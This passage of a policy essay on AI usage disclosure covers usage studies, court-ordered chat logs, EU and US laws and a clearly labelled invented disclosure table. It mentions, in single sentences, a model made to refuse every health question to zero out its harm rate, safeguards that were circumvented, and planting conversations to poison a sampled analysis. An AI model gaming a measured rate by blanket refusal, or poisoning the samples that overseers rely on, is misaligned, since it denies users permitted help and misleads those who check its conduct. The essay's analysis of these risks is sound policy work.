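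This bias works against the company, unlike the one that arises when Claude rates its own success. Anthropic strongly advises against using these groups to measure how common a harm is, which also gives it a ready reply to almost any unwelcome finding. The warning is still sound, and researchers can check it by putting a forced question to WildChat and reading the conversations themselves. Anthropic's remedy is to measure how common something is with fixed categories that include an option for no problem, and to keep the free-form groups for examples.

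The labels have other weaknesses. Anthropic once found that about 3% of conversations didn't clearly fit the description of their group, but it checked only labels for subjects, such as cooking or tax, and not judgements of Claude's behaviour or of users' feelings, which Oxford studied. About 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several subjects, but each conversation goes into a single group.

### Who already reads the conversations

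Developers don't apply the privacy argument evenly. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'* that OpenAI was using hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate possible answers. The contractors don't see usernames, and a filter removes personal details first, though OpenAI admits that the filter misses some. Some conversations came with a summary of the user's past ChatGPT use, which occasionally included where they lived. A few users had asked ChatGPT not to share what they wrote. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human reviewers to improve its models.

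These companies already let contractors read users' conversations to improve their products. It is hard to see why a contractor may read a chat to make ChatGPT's answers warmer, but an auditor may not read a few hundred to check a published rate, if the auditor works behind the same filter and under an equally strict contract. Contractors do work under the company's control, and each additional reader adds some risk, so giving them access doesn't oblige the companies to show the conversations to everyone else.

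A court has also weighed the argument. In July 2025, news organisations suing OpenAI over copyright asked for 120 million ChatGPT logs. OpenAI offered 20 million with personal details removed, then proposed to search those itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. A judge ordered it to produce all 20 million, and another judge upheld the order in January 2026 (Data Privacy + Security Insider, *When Chats Become Evidence*, 2026). The court considered the smaller sample, the removal of personal details, and an order restricting what the parties could do with the logs to be sufficient safeguards together.

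Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) describes the logs as a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024 that excludes business, education and API customers. In March the court ordered OpenAI to turn over another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

Data Privacy + Security Insider points out that when one side runs the searches, the other can't tell whether the results are complete. Researchers who depend on company-run queries have the same problem. The order is a weaker precedent for research than its size suggests, because the court was balancing privacy against the needs of a lawsuit and didn't find that the logs were anonymous. The plaintiffs' lawyers are looking for copied articles, and the public may never learn what else the logs contain.

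### What OpenAI and others offer researchers

OpenAI's closest equivalent to the pilot is the Economic Research Exchange, which OpenAI (2026) launched in June to produce "credible, independent evidence" about the economy. The first group has 14 projects, according to the program's list of collaborators. Each project receives a $25,000 grant, $7,500 a month for a research assistant, and approved data under a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI (2026) says it will not share conversations under any circumstances.

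In some ways the Exchange goes further than Anthropic's pilot. The outside economists do the analysis themselves, and OpenAI's application form lets them request data from ChatGPT, the API and Codex, and ask for it to be linked to outside records. An economist could in principle compare a firm's use of Codex with its later hiring, which Anthropic's groups could not do.

OpenAI's terms are weaker on publication. The company promises independence in design and analysis, but researchers have to coordinate publication with it, partly to ensure "appropriate context". That could require only a footnote explaining the sample, or it could lead to months of argument over an unwelcome headline. Anthropic explicitly gives researchers the right to publish inconvenient findings, but OpenAI's published terms include no similar right. OpenAI's ten suggested questions include job displacement and who fails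 to benefit from AI, but not misuse.

Google doesn't appear to offer outsiders a comparable way to study Gemini. Microsoft's *New cohort of AI Economy Institute Fellows to examine frontier AI firms* introduces outside experts on AI and work, but a fellowship doesn't in itself give them access to Copilot's records.

### Which kind of access answers which question

| Kind of access | What outsiders can check | What they still can't see | Risk to users |
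|---|---|---|---|
| Donated conversations | Full text, sometimes over several years | People who won't donate, and chats that donors leave out | A chat may describe a friend or patient who never agreed |
| Browser panel | Full text as people use a chatbot, across companies | Most use of phone apps | An extension can collect more than it promises |
| Queries run by the company | Their own questions, on real use | Whether the labels are right | Low, apart from leaks through small or manipulated groups |
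| Secure room for vetted researchers | Text and labels, with their own methods | Whatever the company keeps out of the room | Researchers read private chats |
| Auditor who reruns the company's analysis | Whether published figures and exclusions are correct | Answers to questions the company never asked | A few people read a small sample |
| Access compelled by law | Records that a company would rather withhold | Whatever falls outside the order or request | Users have no say |

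In principle, the two methods that rely on volunteers don't need the company's permission. Nicholas notes that browser extensions stop working when a company redesigns its website, and that their legal status in the United States is uncertain. Outside audits of the software can reduce the risk to volunteers. Neither method measures misuse well.

In a secure room, researchers analyse the records on monitored equipment and take out only results that someone has checked. This would suit a question such as how often Claude gives dangerous medical advice, because doctors could read the answers and judge them. No large AI developer appears to have opened such a room to independent researchers. Nicholas points to medicine, where regulators have made drug companies share trial data without serious harm to patients' privacy. But chats can contain anything, unlike trial records, which have fixed fields.

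An outside audit would be the easiest way to settle many disputes about published figures. Anthropic could let an auditor rerun the classifier behind its augmentation and automation shares, read a few hundred conversations, and count what the sampling rules had removed. OpenAI could do the same for its estimates of users in distress. The Imperial College specialists tested whether the released data exposed anyone, but nobody asked them to check whether the data were accurate.

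European law will soon give some researchers access to data without needing the developer's invitation. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, which brings it under the strictest rules of the Digital Services Act. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) expect that vetted researchers will be able to request data from January 2027 to study systemic risks, such as harm to elections, minors or mental health. The designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, which 159.1 million people in the EU use. It is still unclear whether researchers can also obtain data about ordinary chats, where most conversations about illness or despair take place.

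## What a balanced disclosure standard would contain

The Digital Services Act also specifies what online services in Europe must publish, and it is the closest existing law to a standard for reports on use. But legislators designed it for websites where people post things for others to see, so it suits chatbots poorly.

### What the law already requires

Services covered by the Act fill in templates that the European Commission first required for reports published in early 2026. The services report the number of government orders, complaints, actions against content and accounts, and appeals, as well as how often their automatic moderation makes errors.

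Requiring companies to publish figures can reveal facts they would be unlikely to volunteer. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports*, by Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, gives an example from the first reports under the Act. X had more than 2,000 moderators whose main language was English, but at most two each for Dutch, Italian, Polish and several other languages.

Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) shows how awkwardly the rules apply to a chatbot. It covers May to December 2025 and only those parts of Claude.ai that fall under the Act. Anthropic says that the templates don't always suit a service like Claude.ai and that it completed them as far as practicable. This is a fair objection, because a chatbot's main safeguard is refusing requests rather than taking down posts as a social network does, and the templates don't cover how often Claude refused or should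 have refused. They do include banned accounts and web addresses that Anthropic has its search provider block. The report's eight months also overlap two of the half-years in Anthropic's voluntary figures without matching either, so readers can't easily combine the two sets.

According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to assess the risks that ChatGPT poses to minors, users' physical and mental well-being, elections and public security, among other things. It will also need an independent audit. The Commission designated ChatGPT for its search function, which Vermeulen and Lemoine compare with Snapchat's designation for its social network and not its private messages. They argue that OpenAI may still have to assess the chat function as a "related system".

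The public will probably have to wait for the results. The first large platforms completed their risk assessments in August 2023 and published them in November 2024. On the same timetable, OpenAI's first assessment would appear in about April 2028. The Act also doesn't require a risk assessment to include a rate, so OpenAI could describe the danger to people in crisis at length without estimating how many of them get bad answers.

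AI-specific laws require even less disclosure about ordinary use. Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which has them document what a model is meant to do and which uses they forbid. Developers of the most powerful models also promise to monitor them after release and to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, though not to the public. They have ten days to report an incident if a model played a part in someone's death.

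California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. With each new model, they must also publish a short report that lists the model's intended uses. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law mainly covers catastrophes, which it defines as events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The Tumbler Ridge shooting would almost certainly not have qualified, and neither would separate small frauds, however many there were. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours.

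Anthropic makes the same distinction on its transparency page. The framework it wrote to comply with California's SB 53 covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Anthropic lists the economic index among its voluntary commitments, so it could stop publishing the index without breaking that law.

Legislators had good reason to start with catastrophes, because an official who learns within days that a model was stolen may be able to respond. But a developer can comply with all these laws without ever publishing how often its model helps a fraudster or gives dangerous medical advice.

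### What a prospectus has to disclose

A company that sells shares to the American public must disclose anything material, which the Supreme Court defined in 1976 as information that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. This duty is broader than the one in SB 53, and investors can sue if the company misleads them. But nobody certifies the disclosures in advance. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, has the standard notice that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has not passed judgement on the document's accuracy.

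The risk section of Anthropic's S-1 runs to about 69,800 words, more than four times the length of Meta's, according to a count in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the filing's warnings about malware, phishing and attacks on infrastructure, and its statement that misuse in biology could do even greater harm. *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (ABC News, 2026) quotes the company's admission that its safeguards are incomplete and "have been and may in the future again be circumvented".

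The words "have been" matter because American appeal judges have ruled against companies, including Facebook, that presented a risk as hypothetical when it had already come true. Otherwise, companies have an incentive to warn about everything in a prospectus, since investors have a weaker case over a danger it disclosed. A prospectus therefore leans towards bad news, while a benefit report leans towards good news, and readers can't learn from either how common the problems are. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the whole filing and found most of it repetitive. He thinks the filing plays down the danger from AI quite a lot, despite its length.

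The estimate that 5% to 7% of revenue came from customers who broke the rules is an exception, and Anthropic had a financial reason to give it. The filing also shows that more than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The economic index leaves out API traffic that reaches Claude through other companies' clouds, and it doesn't indicate how much traffic that is. Revenue isn't the same as use, but the exclusion is clearly large.

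In *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) complain that Anthropic doesn't break this revenue down by cloud company or disclose what it pays each of them. They want the SEC to ask for more detail because, they argue, other developers preparing to sell shares will treat Anthropic's filing as a precedent.

### Three proposals for reform

In 2024, Bommasani and colleagues made the most detailed proposal for a public report. They drew on the history of social media, where companies chose what to include and could report selectively to their own advantage. Under their six principles, a report should put everything in one place, follow a clear structure, explain the context, cover a list of contents that outsiders drew up, use the same list as every other company, and state how the company calculated each figure. They used the 100 indicators of the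 first Foundation Model Transparency Index as the list.

In a February 2024 comparison with six government policies, including the EU's AI Act, 57 of these indicators appeared in none of the policies. The comparison predates SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but these newer laws mostly add safety frameworks and incident reports. At the time, no major developer disclosed anything for 18 of the indicators, several of which concerned usage and impact.

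Bommasani and colleagues' most useful rule is that a developer withholding a figure should still print the empty field and, where possible, explain why it is empty. The developer may have a decent reason, such as cost, legal liability or competition. Under the theory of silence, companies with bad news could pass for companies that had never measured anything. Explaining the blank makes that harder, at least for companies that explain truthfully.

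Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that companies can use such reports as marketing, that outsiders often can't check them, and that the money spent on them might do more good if it went to reducing risks. Companies can also stop publishing voluntary reports. The number of new ones from large platforms has fallen steeply since 2021, and X stopped updating its transparency site.

Another proposal would use securities law. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O’Reilly and colleagues (2025) build on a 2023 rule that gives public companies four business days to report a cyberattack once they judge it material. They want the same for AI incidents, which they would judge by their effects, such as loans mispriced by a model or compensation owed to customers after a failure. They also want a section on AI in every annual report, official guidance on what counts as material, prosecution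 of companies that exaggerate, and tighter limits on how large a company can grow without going public.

To show the need, they collected 7,856 filings about AI that American companies had made between scheduled reports. A language model rated the 7,440 with enough text as 67% positive, 18% negative and 15% neutral. This is weaker evidence of hidden bad news than it looks, because companies use these filings largely to announce contracts and financial results, and many would probably sound cheerful anyway. A comparison with filings on other subjects would be more informative.

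The greater difficulty is that investors and the public need different information. Suppose a chatbot helps someone take $3 million from sixty pensioners. The loss is less than 0.01% of what Anthropic earned in the first nine months of 2026. It might still become material through a lawsuit or a scandal, but the company would then disclose it only afterwards. Strauss and colleagues partly allow for this by suggesting that companies watch for unusual changes in several rates, including those of harmful answers and successful attempts to get round safeguards, and consider whether a change calls for a filing. A company would then have to know its rates, even if it didn't publish them.

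Anton Leicht's proposal, which MINT Research summarises, would legally require developers to send their usage data to statistical agencies. This would let the agencies link the data to records that developers don't have. If accountants in Ohio began using Claude for bookkeeping in March, an agency could check whether accounting firms there had hired fewer clerks by September.

American statistical agencies also have long experience keeping data confidential. An employee who leaks data collected under a promise of confidentiality can go to prison for up to five years, and the agency can't give the data to prosecutors or regulators as evidence against the company that supplied them. These protections should make developers more willing to hand over unflattering figures, but would disappoint critics who want somebody to act on those figures. And if the agency received only labels, without the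 conversations, it couldn't check whether Claude had labeled the conversations correctly.

The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025, would instead require large employers to report the jobs they cut, fill or leave vacant because of AI. That is closer to what most people want to know, but it depends on managers' opinions of why they let someone go, and it wouldn't cover misuse.

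### What medicine and sustainability reporting have tried

None of these proposals covers how to weigh benefits against harms in a report. Drug trials and corporate sustainability reports have rules on this, and researchers have tested how well the rules work.

In 2004 the CONSORT group, which writes guidelines for reporting clinical trials, published ten recommendations on reporting harms. Researchers should define each harm, explain how they looked for it, give the denominator, and discuss benefits and harms in a balanced way. The method matters because a doctor who asks every patient about headaches will hear of far more than one who waits for complaints. Similarly, a developer with a stricter classifier will find more fraud.

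For many trials, American law goes further and requires a table in a public database listing every serious adverse event, whether or not anyone thinks the drug caused it. The table must give the number of people affected and the number at risk in each group. Researchers must report these harms in the database even if the journal article omits them to save space or because the journal prefers positive results.

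In 2013 Carolina Riveros and colleagues compared 202 trials that had results both in the ClinicalTrials.gov database and in a journal. Serious adverse events were fully reported for 99% of the trials in the database and for 63% in the journals. The same researchers were often responsible for both versions, so the database's reporting form probably accounted for much of the difference.

A disclosure form only helps if developers fill it in. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre checked 4,209 clinical trials whose results were legally due and found in 2020 that 41% had reported on time and 64% had reported at all. The law allowed fines, but the government had not imposed any by then.

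Sustainability reports rely more on a principle. The Global Reporting Initiative (GRI) standards, which thousands of companies use, require a fair account of a company's negative and positive impacts. Companies shouldn't leave out relevant bad news or overemphasise good news, and readers should be able to follow both from year to year. A company that omits a required item must give one of four reasons: the item doesn't apply, the law forbids disclosure, the information is confidential, or the information is missing or incomplete.

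Olivier Boiral, a Canadian management researcher, tested the principle in 2013 on 23 reports from energy and mining companies, all of which claimed one of the two highest grades under GRI's system at the time. He looked for serious negative events at these companies in other sources and found that the reports left out 90% of them.

The two fields differ in many ways, and neither finding comes from an experiment. But the companies Boiral studied mostly failed to deliver the balance they had promised, while researchers given a table with a row for serious harms usually completed that row. A standard for AI developers should therefore rely more on specific items they must report than on a general duty to be fair.

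### A specimen page

A workable standard could have seven rules:

1. The developer measures benefits and harms over the same period and in the same sample.
2. It lists everything it left out of the sample, with the size of each exclusion.
3. It gives rates with error ranges.
4. It states what it doesn't know.
5. An outside body fixes the categories before the period begins.
6. The developer logs every planned result that it withheld, with a reason.
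7. An outside auditor checks the page.

The following tables apply these rules to a made-up developer with a million conversations a month. **Every entry is invented.**

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Period | March 2027 |
| All conversations | 1,000,000 |
| Left out | 200,000 in other companies' software (contracts forbid access); 30,000 that users deleted; 20,000 from people who declined to take part in research |
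| Kept in | Free and paid plans; accounts later banned |
| Sample | 10,000 at random from the remaining 750,000, with names removed; two people read each one |
| Categories | Fixed on 1 February 2027 |
| Not known | Disguised fraud; whether anyone followed dangerous advice; time saved |
| Withheld | 2 of 10 planned results. How users got round the fraud filter: security, until March 2028. Use in one small region: privacy, too few people |
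| Audit | Auditor saw both withheld results, confirmed the exclusions, and read the 40 conversations marked as harmful and 400 others. Agreed with 37 of the 40; found no harm in the 400 |

| Finding (invented) | Count | Rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation was about work | 3,000 of 10,000 | 30% | 29.1% to 30.9% |
| Health question got a correct and useful answer | 680 of 800 | 85% | 82.4% to 87.3% |
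| Health question got a dangerous answer | 24 of 800 | 3% | 2.0% to 4.4% |
| User was visibly preparing a fraud | 16 of 10,000 | 0.16% | 0.09% to 0.26% |
| User was working on a biological or chemical weapon | 0 of 10,000 | None found | Up to 0.03% |

The company can announce that 85% of health answers were correct and useful. A journalist can multiply the 3% that were dangerous by the roughly 60,000 health conversations among the 750,000 and report that the chatbot gives 1,800 dangerous answers a month. Both would be right, and because the two percentages are in adjacent rows, anyone who looks up one will also see the other.

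The list of exclusions lets readers estimate how much the excluded conversations could change the published rate. Suppose a reader suspects that fraud is much more common in the other companies' software, at 0.8%. If she is right, and the deleted and declined conversations resemble the sample, the rate for the whole service would be about 0.29%, nearly twice the published one. She can't prove her suspicion from the page.

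The error ranges cover only chance variation in which conversations were sampled. They don't allow for mistakes by the readers, and the audit can't rule these out. Finding no harm in 400 conversations is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.75%. Among the 9,960 conversations that the readers passed as harmless, that could mean about 75 missed cases, more than the 40 they reported. Having two people read everything therefore protects better against missed harms than a small audit does. The audit is better at catching wrong exclusions, invented reasons and cases that the company labelled too harshly or too leniently.

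### Objections to each rule

A developer might object to the first rule, which requires a shared sample, because different questions need different methods. Ten thousand conversations are enough to estimate how many people ask about work, but they will usually include no weapons research. The rule allows the developer to add a second sample of conversations that its classifiers flagged, as long as it weights them correctly, and to keep describing the gravest cases in threat reports. It would need a trial to measure benefits such as time saved. The rule only stops it from measuring benefits among the month's most enthusiastic customers without measuring harms at all.

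The shared sample also makes gaming easier to spot. A developer could easily cut its rate of dangerous health answers from 3% to zero by having its model refuse every question about health, but the 85% in the row above would also fall to zero.

Listing exclusions may reveal commercial secrets, such as how much business comes through a particular partner. Rounding the size of each exclusion would avoid most of this problem, and a company that has told investors that more than 40% of its revenue comes through cloud marketplaces has little reason to withhold a similar figure from its usage study. A list can also help fraudsters, some of whom will move to other companies' software if they learn that nobody examines traffic there. But many of them probably know already, since they can test a service, and a developer that finds such a gap should close it. The rule could let the developer delay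 disclosure for a few months while it does.

Rates are the disclosure most likely to backfire, because a developer that is the only one to publish them can look worse than rivals that publish nothing, and then stop. All large developers should therefore publish on the same day, preferably because a law requires it. Without a law, an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic helped to found, could coordinate the date, though any member could leave. Using the same method matters as much as the date, because otherwise the company that searches hardest will report the most harm.

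A section on unknowns can turn into padding because lawyers would be tempted to list every conceivable unknown, as in the 69,800 words of risk factors. The standard could limit the section to the required categories and have developers state what they would need to do to find each answer. A developer would then write "We don't know whether users followed dangerous advice, and would have to survey them" rather than "Our understanding of user behaviour may be incomplete", which is too vague to be useful.

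Categories that an outside body fixes in advance will sometimes miss new harms. If people discover in April how to clone a relative's voice, a list from February won't include it. Developers should therefore be free to add categories but not to drop them, and when a definition changes, they should publish one period's figures under both versions. Announcing sampling dates in advance also creates a privacy problem. The attack on Anthropic's summarising tool depended on planting conversations in a sample, which is easier for someone who knows the dates. A register could keep them secret until sampling ends.

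The public log of withheld results might discourage research inside the company, because managers may avoid studies that could produce awkward findings. Limiting the log to studies the company registered in advance would let staff explore without announcing each query. Even if the company registered only studies likely to flatter it, it would still have to report on the compulsory categories, whether or not it wanted to study them.

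A company's stated reason for withholding a result can also be false, so the auditor has to see the withheld results. GRI's four permitted reasons for omitting information are a decent starting point, but the standard should add security as a reason and define "confidential" narrowly enough that a company can't withhold results just because they are embarrassing.

The audit and the reading it checks raise the most serious privacy concerns, because strangers would see what people wrote about their illnesses. On a service the size of the invented one, the sample of 10,000 would include 1 in 75 of the eligible conversations. A service with hundreds of millions of users would not need a larger sample, because the precision of an estimate depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the service, so the sample would be a tiny fraction of its conversations. Some developers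 already have contractors read chats to improve their models. Removing names and respecting refusals reduces the intrusion but doesn't end it, and some users will reasonably dislike it.

Cost is a serious objection only for small firms. A year of one reader's time is a trivial expense for a company with billions in revenue, but a significant one for a start-up with six employees. SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply their main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a disclosure standard could use a similar threshold. It should also have a threshold based on users, because some small companies run companion chatbots with millions of devoted users. Firms below both thresholds could still publish the exclusions and the unknowns, which would cost very little.

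Anthropic says that independent parties review the reports it publishes every three to six months on the risks of its systems. Adding a similar review of usage figures would mostly extend a principle the company has already accepted, although the reviewers would have to see some conversations.

### Where the parties would still disagree

Developers, critics and regulators could all accept the seven rules and still disagree about what to put in them. The hardest disagreement would be over what counts as harm. Most people would include fraud, but they would disagree about erotic stories between consenting adults, a partisan speech that a student asks for, or a chatbot that a lonely man talks to every evening. Critics would want the table of harms to have rows for all of these, if only to learn how common they are. Developers would answer that listing a use there already judges it harmful. A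 neutral heading such as "sensitive uses" might settle some cases, but probably not the political ones.

In the United States, a disclosure requirement also raises a constitutional question. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The judges thought the law probably violated the companies' freedom of speech by forcing them to express opinions on contested subjects. A requirement to count dangerous medical answers might survive more easily than one to count "political manipulation", because it is closer to plain fact. European regulators have more freedom to require such reports, so American readers may end up learning about American chatbots from reports that European law requires.

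Regulators would also disagree with critics about secrecy. Officials who want to hear about an incident within 72 hours will get a franker account if the company knows it won't be made public. California therefore keeps individual incident reports out of its public records and will publish anonymous summaries. Critics would reply that officials can neglect a warning that nobody else has seen. Both concerns apply less to a monthly rate, which implicates nobody in particular, than to a report on a single incident.

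Even with a perfect disclosure page, readers would need something to compare the rates with. Three dangerous answers per hundred health questions sounds terrible compared with a good doctor, who may not be available, but might sound acceptable compared with an ordinary web search. Developers would want to print such a comparison next to the rate, and critics would suspect them of choosing whichever alternative did worst. An outside body could fix the comparison in advance, along with the categories, but someone would first have to fund a study of how often doctors or web searches give dangerous answers to the same questions.
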